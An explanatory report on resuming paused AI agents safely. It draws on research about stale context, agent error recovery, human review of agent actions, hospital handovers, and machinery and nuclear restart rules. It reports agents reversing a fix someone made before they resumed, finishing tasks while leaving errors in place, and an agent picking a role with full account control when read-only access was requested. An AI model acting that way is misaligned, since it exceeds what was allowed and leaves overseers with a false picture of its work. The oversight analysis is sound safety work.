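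More reasoning effort improved accuracy almost entirely by making models search. Across seven models, raising effort from low to high increased accuracy by an average of 28.1 points and reduced failures without a relevant search by an average of 28.9 points.

In the invoice example, "Has anyone paid this since Friday?" is the direct question. The clerk's actual message, "The account is genuine, go ahead", is much closer to the indirect one. A company could instruct the agent to verify everything it relies on. Phukan and colleagues expect that this would help but did not try it, and they warn that it becomes a lot of work. An agent that recommends a speaker assumes without saying so that the speaker is alive, so it first has to list such assumptions and then check each one for every candidate. Paying an invoice involves far fewer assumptions, and they're nearly the same every time, so someone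 can write them down once and have a program check them.

Phukan and colleagues also found that a rarely changing fact can matter a great deal. Whether a colleague has paid by hand is one such fact.

The events were real, but the researchers wrote the requests and kept only those for which the model, without search, had named the affected person all three times. The results therefore estimate how often a model catches a mistake it would otherwise make, not how often its everyday answers are out of date. Also, the period the model had missed began at the end of its training, whereas for a resumed agent it begins at the checkpoint.

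### Notes that remain wrong after the first surprise

Newer models have the same difficulty with notes they wrote themselves. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on a series of 16 to 32 tasks in each of 18 simulated applications, such as ticket booking or backup management. The agents could save what they learned for later tasks. At certain points, the researchers made an unannounced change, such as moving a resource or altering a permission, which made some of the saved notes false and left others valid. Lookups used up a limited budget, so an agent couldn't rediscover everything each time.

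| Model | Average score, all tasks | Average score, first task after a change | Required updates in the notes after that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3% |

No model recorded more of the updates than Gemini 4 Argon. Keeping notes was still worthwhile, since these three models averaged only 22 to 26 points without them.

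The agents gradually updated their notes. In 487 cases where an agent had recorded the old facts correctly, the share of replacement facts that appeared in its notes rose from 21% after the first affected task to 65% after the fourth. The agents kept about 90% of the notes that were still valid. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because a task may not reveal everything that has changed.

For routine work, a poor first task followed by recovery may be acceptable. But the invoice agent's first task on Monday is the payment, so it would learn from its mistake only after the money was sent.

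### When a fresh look helps and when it does harm

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is harmless to make every agent look again when it resumes. The agent, based on the small model Qwen3-14B, did household tasks in a text game. A quarter of the way through, the researchers replaced what the agent saw with what it had seen two actions earlier, without changing the game itself. They then split the run into two copies. One continued as before, and the other took an extra "look" action, which returned a current description. Because the copies were identical up to that point, any difference in the result came from the extra look.

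| What the agent had seen | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated description | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |
| Correct description | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |

These figures cover 106 tasks, and both net effects are small enough to be due to chance. In a further 100 tasks, the net effects were +4 and 0. The counts of individual tasks show that, despite an average gain of 6.6 points, the agent failed ten tasks it would have finished if nobody had interfered.

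Another experiment, on 67 tasks, compared fully refreshing the agent's information with asking it to replan from what it already had, as a prompt such as "check whether your plan still makes sense" does. When the intervention came four actions after an outdated description, the refresh raised success by 13.4 points, while replanning raised it by only 1.5. When the description was correct and the intervention came immediately, replanning lowered success by 14.9 points and a refresh lowered it by 9.

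In a third version, the agent took the "look" action but the researchers hid the result from it. This still raised success by 10.4 points and rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh rescued, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the new information. The experiment doesn't establish what caused it, but perhaps an extra step is enough to get a small model unstuck.

Xiao and colleagues used the paired runs to train a rule that decides when to refresh. Let $p_0$ be the estimated chance of success if the agent simply continues, and $p_1$ the chance after a refresh. The rule scores a refresh as

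$$u = (1-p_0)\,p_1 - \lambda\, p_0\,(1-p_1)$$

The first term is large when the agent would probably fail alone and succeed with a refresh, and the second is large when a refresh would probably spoil a success. The experiment used $\lambda = 2$, so spoiling a success counts double. If $p_0$ is 0.7 and $p_1$ is 0.8, the score is $0.24 - 0.28 = -0.04$, so the agent continues without a refresh even though one would slightly improve its chances. For a refresh, the rule also requires that the agent has probably received a faulty description and that its estimated risk of failure exceeds a threshold.

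On 75 new tasks, each run with a correct description and with three kinds of faulty description, the rule triggered a refresh in 16.3% of runs and raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%. It turned 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures, and it never triggered a refresh when the description was correct. A simpler rule that only checked for signs of a faulty description did almost as well, and the difference could be due to chance.

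A larger model may be less easily distracted by one additional true statement, and information that is two moves old in a game is a poor proxy for information that is a weekend old. Still, the harm in these tests came from interrupting the model, and a program can check a ledger without interrupting the agent. It can compare Friday's values with Monday's and notify the agent only if they differ.

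### Resuming just after a mistake

Sometimes an agent overlooks a change that it caused itself. *SecondChance* contains 129 checkpoints from just after an agent made an error in a simulated environment. In one, the agent had turned on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the tool had reported success. Twelve models continued from these checkpoints with four levels of help. A full recovery meant correcting the error, finishing the task and damaging nothing else. If there was a user, the agent also had to tell them about the error.

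| Help | Errors corrected, all models | Errors corrected, GPT-6.1-sol | Full recovery, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Told that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Told which action was wrong | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Given a repair plan | 11% | 43% | 27% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best of the twelve, although it ran on only 75 of the checkpoints. The help in the second row made almost no difference. It was roughly what a clerk provides by writing "something went wrong with the last payment". The repair plan relied on investigation that somebody else had already done, and it described what the action had changed, how to undo it where the researchers had found a way, and when to involve the user.

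The rates would be higher if every error were repairable. The researchers proved that 15 were not and couldn't tell whether another 57 were. The best model with a plan fully recovered 54% of the time on the repairable errors in the two environments where all the models ran.

Agents often finished the task without fixing the error. In a set of simulated personal apps, 84 continuations passed the test for the original task, but 40 of them left the error in place, which in some cases was a duplicate payment. An empty invoice queue on Monday afternoon would likewise not show that the error had been fixed.

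In a control experiment, the researchers' software corrected the error before the agent resumed, but the agent undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. If the clerk fixes the supplier record by hand while the agent's history still contains the old account number, the agent could change the record back. The clerk's answer should therefore mention the fix as well as the approval.

The researchers also followed 30 runs state by state to find out when repair stopped being possible. They could identify the exact moment in nine runs. In all nine it was the mistaken action itself, so only a check before the action could have helped. Another 14 errors were still repairable at the end of the run.

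Each model had one attempt at each combination of checkpoint and level of help, and it usually started from a history that another model had written. This makes the comparison fair, but a model might handle its own history better or worse.

### When rechecking takes too long

The strongest case against starting over with fresh information comes from agents that click on screens. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) distinguishes four moments: when something changes, when the agent can observe the change, when its decision becomes final, and when the action arrives. Agents with the same response time can therefore fail in different ways. An agent may never see the change, may decide from an old view when a newer one is available, may make a decision that is right when it becomes final but wrong when the action arrives, or may act after the deadline.

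In the main test, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B had to click a moving balloon. If the balloon moved while the model was thinking, the software either kept the original click, restarted the model with a new screenshot, or kept the decision to click and updated only the position. The table shows the number of successes in 100 trials. The last row is for a test in which the agent had to type a login code instead of clicking a balloon.

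| What changed | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon moves 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

At 2 pixels per second, the original click was still close enough to succeed every time, but restarting made the attempt fail every time. A restart added up to 6.1 seconds, whereas an update took about a thousandth of a second. When the screen changed once and then stayed still, restarting worked nearly every time.

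Like the login code, an invoice changes only once, so a few seconds of rechecking do no harm. An agent that buys at a market price or books the last seat on a train is in a situation more like the moving balloon. It should look again after a long pause, but if the model reconsiders everything each time a value changes, it could never catch up.

Updating has limits too. In another task, the agent had to follow a trading signal that reversed while the agent was thinking. Substituting a new position or value didn't help, because the whole decision had become wrong and the model had to decide again. Chen and Wang also wrote separate update methods for each task, and their five tasks were small and artificial. A general agent has no ready-made program to identify which part of its plan is out of date.

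Updates can also conflict with a clearance. If the software reads the latest account number from the supplier record just before paying, that number may not be the one the clerk approved. A changed account or amount therefore has to go back to the clerk.

### What to compute for the agent

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) compares several ways of telling an agent about a change. The agent had to answer questions from a set of files, and the researchers altered a file right after the agent read it. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40.

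| What the agent received | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| A notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The old and new text, which it had to view before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Automatic removal or replacement of the outdated text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In the last row, software swaps in the new text if the change is small. If the change is larger, it removes the old text and makes the agent reread the file. With Claude Sonnet 5, this method used less than half as much text as making the agent view the differences, and somewhat less than doing nothing. All three models answered every question correctly when no file changed, so the errors in the other rows came from outdated information.

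The perfect scores come from 40 constructed tasks in which every change went through a channel the software monitored. Liu and colleagues designed their system so that developers can connect it to databases and other sources, but tested it only with files.

An agent with accurate information also needs to reason about it before acting. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two small Qwen models that moved files while locks on the files opened and closed. When a later event made an old note wrong, a model that didn't reason before each action barely responded to the event. An accurate table of the locks did not make up for the missing reasoning. When the researchers supplied reasoning written for a slightly different history, the models followed it even where their own history contradicted it. A resumed agent could be misled in the same way by its own reasoning from before it stopped, or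 by a person's mistaken summary.

For the invoice agent, a sensible division of the work would be:

| Task at resumption | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Work out how long the pause lasted and which deadlines have passed | Software, which states the conclusion as well as the dates |
| Find out whether anyone has paid the invoice | Software, which asks the ledger and the bank every time |
| Report what people changed by hand | The clerk, or a log that the agent receives with the clearance |
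| Replace outdated values in the agent's history | Software, which keeps the old values in a separate record |
| Block a payment if the status or the approved details have changed | Software outside the model, just before the payment |
| Decide what to do about a change, such as a partial payment | The model, with fresh reasoning, or the clerk if money is at stake |
| Spot changes that nobody thought to list | The model, as an extra |

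None of these experiments tested the whole arrangement, and none had an agent make a real payment after a real weekend. The evidence is strongest for stating conclusions and replacing outdated text, where the improvements were large and every model that had been making mistakes benefited. It is weakest for the last row. A model might notice a Sunday email from the supplier withdrawing the invoice, but only if it opens the mailbox, and models often didn't search even when instructed to.

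## Studies of people who clear exceptions and hand work over

The clerk is the obvious person to catch Saturday's payment if the model overlooks it, but how reliable a clearance is depends on how closely the clerk pays attention and what the clerk knows. Psychologists have measured limits on both. Anthropic has also run a large experiment on how well people review an AI agent's actions.

### People who only watch

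A person who supervises automation usually knows less about the current state of the work than someone who is doing it. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In one classic test, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and then the system failed. After the failure, they made decisions more slowly, which was associated with poor awareness of the situation. The most likely cause was that they had been taking in information passively instead of working it out. The effect depended on how much control people had kept.

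A clerk who used to pay every invoice would know that a colleague sometimes pays one by hand at the weekend. After a year of only answering the agent's queries, the clerk may no longer think of that possibility.

One remedy is to leave part of the task with the person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared pilots working with no automation, full automation, and partial automation, in which the computer found and identified a target but the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The study recommends leaving the final release to the pilot. For invoices, the equivalent would be for an agent to prepare the payment and a clerk to release it.

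Handing control to a driver is harder than handing an invoice to a clerk, because an unpaid invoice can normally wait until the clerk has caught up. In a car with level 3 automation, the driver may do other things as long as they can take over on request. They can safely ignore an optional request, but ignoring a mandatory one can lead to a crash. A remote assistant who advises a driverless car has seen none of the drive before the call, and a Waymo car has already acted on an assistant's mistaken advice.

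### Losing one's place

Clerks also get interrupted. Suppose the clerk has phoned the supplier and is about to check the ledger when a colleague asks a question. A minute later the clerk returns to the screen, wrongly believes the ledger check is done, and clears the exception.

*Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) measured how often 300 students did the wrong step after a short interruption. The students repeated a cycle of seven small decisions whose order followed the letters of the word "unravel". About every six steps, a box appeared and they had to type a few characters before going on. Typing two characters took 2.8 seconds on average and doubled the rate at which students then did the wrong step, while typing four took 4.4 seconds and tripled it.

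Interrupted students who chose the right step were as likely as before to answer it correctly. The extra errors appeared only at the first step after the interruption. So the clerk in the example might skip comparing two account numbers or do it twice, but would still compare them accurately.

The students knew the order by heart and had a sheet with the rules for each step beside the computer throughout. A list of instructions on the clerk's screen would therefore probably not prevent these errors. The list would also have to record which steps the clerk has finished.

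People take longer to recover from longer interruptions, as Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) found in three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute (*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*). More demanding interruptions also slowed people down. Hodgetts and Jones found the same two effects with a puzzle that people solve by moving discs in a planned order. These experiments measured seconds, so they can't predict how much a clerk forgets over a weekend.

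In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) propose that old intentions fade gradually and compete with the current one. People act on whichever intention is most active at a given moment, and because activation fluctuates, they sometimes act on the wrong one. To recall an intention they have set aside, they need a cue that was present when they set it aside, so that the two became linked, and is present again when they return. Altmann and Trafton tested the model against data from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which is very different from office work. Still, the model suggests that a half-finished query should look the same when the clerk reopens it, with the same heading and invoice number in the same place.

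The theory also implies that people benefit from a moment to prepare before they switch tasks. In two earlier exploratory experiments, Hodgetts and Jones gave people a short time before the interrupting task began, and in the first experiment people resumed their original task significantly faster. An office could let the clerk finish a line and mark the place before a new query takes over the screen.

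None of this helps a clerk who opens the query for the first time on Monday. The agent set the task aside, so the clerk has no memory of it and relies entirely on notes from the agent and colleagues.

### How many dangerous actions people catch

Before changing Claude Code's default, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved the agent's actions as they went. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved. Anthropic then ran its automatic check on the same commands.

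The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automatic check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row matters most to a company that hopes people will catch what the software misses. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check let through, about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it caught. Some of the same commands seem to have been hard for both the testers and the software to recognise, so adding the testers' judgement to the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

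Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the experiment favours it in some ways. The testers had no code or money of their own at stake. A fair comparison also needs the share of harmless commands that each side refused, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't give that share for this experiment. But even if real users refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

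Records of actual use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check. A model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may do different work, so the approval method may not explain the difference.

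The pilots with the final say over a weapon stayed more alert, but the testers, who had the final say over every command, still missed most of the dangerous ones. One plausible reason is that the pilots had one consequential decision to make, while the testers had a long run of requests, nearly all of which were safe to approve.

### Asking less often

The usual objection to adding confirmations is that each new one makes people less careful with the rest. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, saw error messages so often that they became used to pressing a key to continue. Anthropic calls the modern version of this problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

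The tester experiment supports the objection. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused about 5%. Tiredness or boredom could explain part of the drop, since testers who have seen 50 requests have also been working longer.

Anthropic also cites Claude Code users' 97% approval rate for requests. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were dangerous. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. A company that adds a confirmation may therefore end up with fewer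 real reviews than before.

The natural reply is to ask rarely and give people more to go on. Asking rarely would help, but by less than one might hope. Let $f$ be the share of dangerous actions that still reach a person after software has filtered out the routine ones, $c$ the share that a fresh reviewer catches, and $c_0$ the share that people catch when they see everything. Fewer requests are better only if

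$$f \cdot c > c_0$$

If $c$ is 17% and $c_0$ is the testers' average of 13.6%, the filter must pass on at least 80% of the dangerous actions to break even. With a perfect filter, the reviewer would still miss five out of six dangerous actions.

By the same arithmetic, a plain approval request seems a poor last step after an automatic alarm. If Anthropic's check had sent the 937 commands it blocked to fresh reviewers instead, and the reviewers had caught 17%, they would have stopped about 160. A warning would presumably make reviewers more careful than an ordinary request does, but they would have to catch nearly all of the commands to match automatic blocking.

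So most of the improvement has to come from better information, but there is less evidence about that. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Users can see from a plan what the agent is trying to achieve, which they often can't see from a single command. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

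The clearest test of whether better information helps a reviewer used software as the reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave its automatic check more context, including whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. On a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the check with more context caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. People might gain as much from the same context, but Anthropic's tester experiment didn't vary what the request showed or report how long testers spent on it. It also didn't test whether a list of changes since the stop makes a clerk more accurate.

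### A structured handover between doctors

Hospitals have better evidence on what happens when people hand over unfinished work in a fixed format. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues followed nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada, where doctors in training hand over their patients at the end of a shift.

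In the new format, called I-PASS, the outgoing doctor gave the severity of each patient's illness, a summary, a list of tasks, and what to do if something went wrong. The incoming doctor then repeated the main points back. Doctors handed over patients in writing and aloud. They also received a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, and feedback from senior colleagues who watched them.

The researchers counted errors for six months before the change and six months after it, at the same time of year, in 10,740 admissions altogether.

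| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes per patient for the spoken handover | 2.4 | 2.5 |

After the handover changed, errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The rate of unpreventable harm didn't change significantly, which is a useful check because a better handover shouldn't affect it. Two doctors classified each incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change, although they initially agreed on only about 70% of incidents.

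All the hospitals adopted the format, so there was no comparison group, and something else may have contributed to the fall in errors. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, although handovers improved at all nine. One hospital went from 54.0 errors per 100 admissions to 29.8, and without it the overall fall would be about 17%. Medication errors, the largest group, hardly changed.

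For a company designing a hand-back, the study is good evidence that passing on work in a fixed format can prevent mistakes while adding little time. It can't establish that the written list caused the improvement, because the hospitals introduced the list, the spoken part, the repetition and the training together.

### When the receiver is an agent

The comparison holds best when a clerk receives the query, either from the agent or from another clerk. It is weaker when the clerk hands the query back to the agent, because the receiver is then a machine.

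An incoming doctor can ask what a note means, walk to the bedside and see that the patient looks worse than the note suggests. The agent has the clerk's message, its saved state and whatever it looks up, and in the search experiments, models often didn't look. If the clerk forgets to mention something, the agent is less likely than a doctor to discover it.

A doctor who repeats a plan back correctly has probably understood it, but an agent may state a fact and then ignore it, as some models did with the health check. Software should therefore compare the agent's next action with what the clerk approved, as EffectMatch does, and not rely on the agent's summary.

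The two doctors also have much the same training. The clerk knows the suppliers but has no reason to know that LangGraph reruns a whole step after a pause, so the framework has to include that in the record.

Handing work to software is easier than handing it to a person in one respect. Software can stay paused until the clerk has filled in every field and the ledger has responded, and it will do so as reliably on a busy day as on a quiet one.

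### What the clerk should see

A message such as "New bank details. Approve?" prompts the clerk to answer only the question about the account. A screen based on the evidence above would show a little more information.

| On the screen | For the invoice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the stop, under a heading that stays the same | "Invoice account differs from supplier record" | Theory of memory cues |
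| What the agent has done and what is pending, with times | "Emailed supplier Friday 16:40. Payment not sent by agent" | Hospital handovers |
| Which checks the clerk has finished | "Supplier phoned: yes. Ledger and bank checked: no" | Interruption experiments |
| What has changed since the stop | "8,400 euros left the account for this supplier on Saturday" | Helped AI agents, untested for clerks |
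| What will happen after the click | "One payment of 8,400 euros to the new account, then the rest of the queue" | Reasoning from the gap between an approval and its effects |
| What the agent should do if something doesn't fit | "If the bank shows a payment, stop and ask again" | Hospital handovers |

The fourth row would have prevented the double payment, but only if the software had queried the bank. The ledger had no entry for Saturday, so a list of changes drawn from the ledger alone would have been empty. The clerk might have taken that as proof that nothing had happened. The screen should list the sources the software checked and the time of each check. I-PASS documents similarly gave dates for laboratory results and vital signs.

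The fifth row covers approvals that permit more than the person meant. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role that would have given full control of the account. An automatic check compared the request with the action's effect and blocked the action. A clerk can make the same comparison if the screen shows both the request and the effect. For example, a clerk who sees that approval covers this payment and "then the rest of the queue" can choose to release only this payment.

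It may also help to ask the clerk for something they could learn only by doing the check, such as the last four digits of the account number the supplier read out. None of these studies tried this, and a hurried clerk could copy the digits from the invoice unless the screen hides them.

A company can measure how careful its clerks are by copying Anthropic's method. From time to time it would insert a query with a clear mistake, such as an invoice that the bank already shows as paid, and make sure that approving it pays nobody. If clerks catch $n$ such queries out of $n$, the true rate $c$ is, with 95% confidence, at least

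$$c \ge 0.05^{1/n}$$

For twenty out of twenty, that comes to about 86%. Five out of five would establish only 55%, which is not enough to let an agent process a queue of payments based on the clerk's click.

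## What safety rules require before a machine restarts

When the clerk clicks "approve", the agent framework treats the click as both an answer and a signal to start. Builders of industrial machinery have to keep the two separate, because a press that starts while someone is clearing a jam can crush a hand. Industries wrote their restart rules long before AI agents needed restarting, often after accidents. The rules record what regulators and engineers agreed on, but not how many accidents each requirement prevents.

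### Releasing the stop and starting the machine

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets out how manufacturers must design machines for the EU market. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers equipment with moving parts, so it does not apply to an agent that pays invoices.

After someone presses an emergency stop, the stop command must stay in force until somebody deliberately releases the button. Releasing it "shall not restart the machinery or related product but only permit restarting". To restart the machine, a person normally has to use a control meant for starting it. The same requirement applies to restarting after any other stoppage, "whatever the cause", and to making a significant change in operating conditions.

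Whoever releases the button has judged that the emergency is over, but starting the machine requires a separate judgment that it can run, which depends on other things, such as whether anyone is standing behind it. In the invoice example, the clerk's answer would release the hold, and the payment would need a separate start signal. A second click by the same clerk would technically meet such a rule but add very little protection, because Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command. A program that starts the payment only after checking the ledger and the bank would add more protection.

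The Regulation also requires that, if a machine has a movable guard with an interlock, its dangerous functions cannot start until the guard is closed. A missing or failed part in the guard must prevent starting, or stop the machine. Likewise, a bank lookup that times out should block the agent's payment, just as a lookup that finds Saturday's payment would. Developers can easily get this wrong, because an empty reply may look the same as "no payment found".

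If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. A company could handle invoices the same way. If an employee started paying an invoice by hand, the agent could no longer pay it, but anyone could still put it on hold.

After a power cut or a lost network connection, a machine must not start unexpectedly, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once someone has given the stop command. An agent can easily fail the second requirement if the framework restores a checkpoint saved before the stop command, because the restored state doesn't include the command. The company therefore has to store the command outside the checkpoint, and the framework has to look for it before every start.

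### Restarting without a person

In automatic mode, a machine may restart by itself, "provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation". A bottling line that has run out of bottles could start again when more arrive, as long as its guards keep people away from the moving parts. By the same reasoning, an invoice agent that lost its connection could resume reading and drafting by itself but wait for a person before paying.

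How strict this exception is depends on what the manufacturer judges hazardous in its risk assessment. The assessment has to consider foreseeable misuse and, for machines that change their own behaviour, the changes the manufacturer can foresee. A fence around a robot makes the assessment fairly easy. An AI agent with access to email and a bank account has no physical barrier around it, although a payment limit that the bank enforces similarly restricts financial harm.

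The Machinery Regulation also covers machines that move around on their own, such as a robot that carries pallets through a warehouse. The person responsible for watching the machine, called the supervisor, can do so remotely and doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is off. Through that function, the supervisor can only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. These orders must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. The machine must still carry out its safety functions itself, so a mistaken order to start shouldn't cause it to hit somebody.

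Read literally, the condition about seeing the working area applies to stopping as well as starting. A company that adapts it for agents should apply it only to starting, since a worried employee ought to be able to stop an agent without first understanding the whole situation. The condition works well for starting because it would prevent a clerk from releasing the payment from a phone notification, with no view of the ledger or the bank.

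### A lock for each worker

The Machinery Regulation is for manufacturers, while *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a 1989 standard from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, is for employers whose staff repair and maintain machines. Before starting work, an employee shuts the machine down, disconnects it from its energy source, and puts a personal lock on the disconnecting device. A push button or selector switch doesn't qualify as that device because it only controls the machine, without physically blocking the energy. Taking away the agent's access to the payment service is closer to a lockout than using a pause setting in the agent framework, which is more like a push button.

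The employee also has to release or restrain any stored energy, such as pressure in a pipe, and verify that the machine is isolated. For an AI agent, the equivalent of stored energy is work it has already set in motion, such as scheduled jobs, queued payments, or a request waiting at the bank. These can still take effect while the agent is paused, so the clerk needs to know about them before correcting the supplier record.

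OSHA requires four things before a machine starts again. The right-hand column gives a possible counterpart for each.

| For the machine | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Clear away tools and other items, and check that the machine's parts are intact | Remove temporary settings, and check that the saved parts belong together |
| Check that everyone is clear of the machine | Check that nobody else is handling the invoice |
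| Have each employee remove their own lock | Have everyone who placed a hold lift their own |
| Tell affected employees that the locks are off | Tell the accounts department that the agent is about to pay again |

Affected employees must also be told about a lockout before it begins. If the accounts department had received such a notice on Friday, the employee who paid the invoice on Saturday would at least have known that the agent was holding it.

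When a group works on a machine, each authorised employee adds a personal lock and removes it when they stop working, so the machine can't start while anyone is still working on it. With separate holds, the clerk's phone call would lift only the hold for the bank details. If the treasurer had stopped payments because cash was short, that hold would remain.

If a lock's owner has gone home, OSHA lets the employer have the lock removed under a documented procedure that is just as safe as having the owner remove it. The employer must verify that the owner isn't on site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know about the removal before they resume work there. Companies with AI agents will need a similar procedure for when the clerk who put an invoice on hold is on holiday. It is easy to forget to tell the clerk when they return, but a clerk who still believes the invoice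 is on hold may tell the supplier so, or pay it by hand.

Sometimes employees have to run the machine briefly during a repair to test it. They clear the area, remove the locks and switch it on, then switch it off and put the locks back before continuing the repair. An agent could likewise pay a single invoice and go back on hold while the clerk checks the result with the bank.

If a device can't be locked, employees attach a tag with a warning such as "Do Not Operate". OSHA requires training in the limits of tags, which "may evoke a false sense of security". An instruction such as "don't pay this invoice" works like a tag because the agent may ignore it, just as agents in *SecondChance* sometimes undid a correction. A payment service that blocks the transfer works like a lock.

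The full procedure doesn't apply to minor servicing during normal production if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and other measures protect the employee effectively. Without this exemption, people would have to lock out a machine for every small adjustment, and many would probably find ways around the rule, much as users of Claude Code wrote broad rules to avoid approval requests. A company could similarly reserve the full set of checks for stops that involve money or other external effects.

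### Two failed shutdowns at Salem

The lockout rules deal with hazards that people can mostly find by inspecting the machine. The fault at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey was much harder to see. Salem's Unit 1 had two "ATWS events", on 22 and 25 February 1983, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) letter *Transmittal of NUREG-0977 Relative to the ATWS Events at Salem Generating Station* (1983). ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", which means that a disturbance the designers expected is not followed by the rapid automatic shutdown, or trip, that should follow it.

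According to the NRC, an operator tripped the reactor by hand on 22 February at almost the same moment as the automatic shutdown signal. Because the reactor shut down, nobody recognised that the automatic system had failed, and the plant restarted. Three days later the automatic shutdown failed again, and operators had to stop the reactor by hand.

What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event* traces the failure to two circuit breakers that should have opened. They didn't because a part of the trip mechanism was binding in both, after excessive wear from improper maintenance. The plant restarted after the first event with this problem still unfixed.

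The operator's quick reaction on 22 February prevented harm but also hid the fault. Something similar could happen with invoices. If the agent's check for duplicate payments fails and a clerk happens to cancel the second payment in time, the supplier receives the right amount and the books look fine. If the agent resumes on that basis, it runs without a working check.

After the second failure, the plant needed much more than new breakers to get permission to restart. The NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (29 March 1983) covers equipment, operating procedures, training, the operators' response and nine management issues. These issues include work orders, testing after maintenance, how quickly the plant reports events, and the review that follows a trip. The broad scope seems sensible, since new breakers would also wear out under the same poor maintenance.

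In July, the NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), known as Generic Letter 83-28, extended the lessons to everyone who operated a reactor, had applied for an operating licence or held a construction permit. It called for action in four areas: post-trip review, including its programme, procedures and data collection; the classification of equipment and dealings with its suppliers; testing after maintenance; and the reliability of the shutdown system.

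The first Salem event suggests that such a review has to establish both why the reactor tripped and whether each safety system worked as it should. Reviewers need records precise enough to distinguish an automatic signal from a manual one sent moments later, and a description of what should have happened to compare them with. They also need criteria for an acceptable restart and a named person with the authority to refuse one. Otherwise, reviewers are likely to accept again that the reactor is ready to restart simply because it shut down.

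The same review would suit an agent after a fault or a halt for misbehaviour. The reviewer should check that the supplier has received only one payment, but should also go through the log to see whether the duplicate check ran, what it returned, and who or what stopped the second payment. If only the clerk stopped it, the agent stays paused until somebody has repaired the check. This review would be more work than it's worth for an ordinary approval request, where no safeguard should have acted yet.

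It would be hard to tell how much the reviews improved safety, even if failed shutdowns had clearly dropped afterwards. The NRC sent its letter to the whole industry at once, which left no comparison group in the United States, and it asked for changes in all four areas together.

### What the AI Act and AWS have on restarting

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, text as of 27 July 2026) covers human oversight of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 14 has no requirement about restarting the system.

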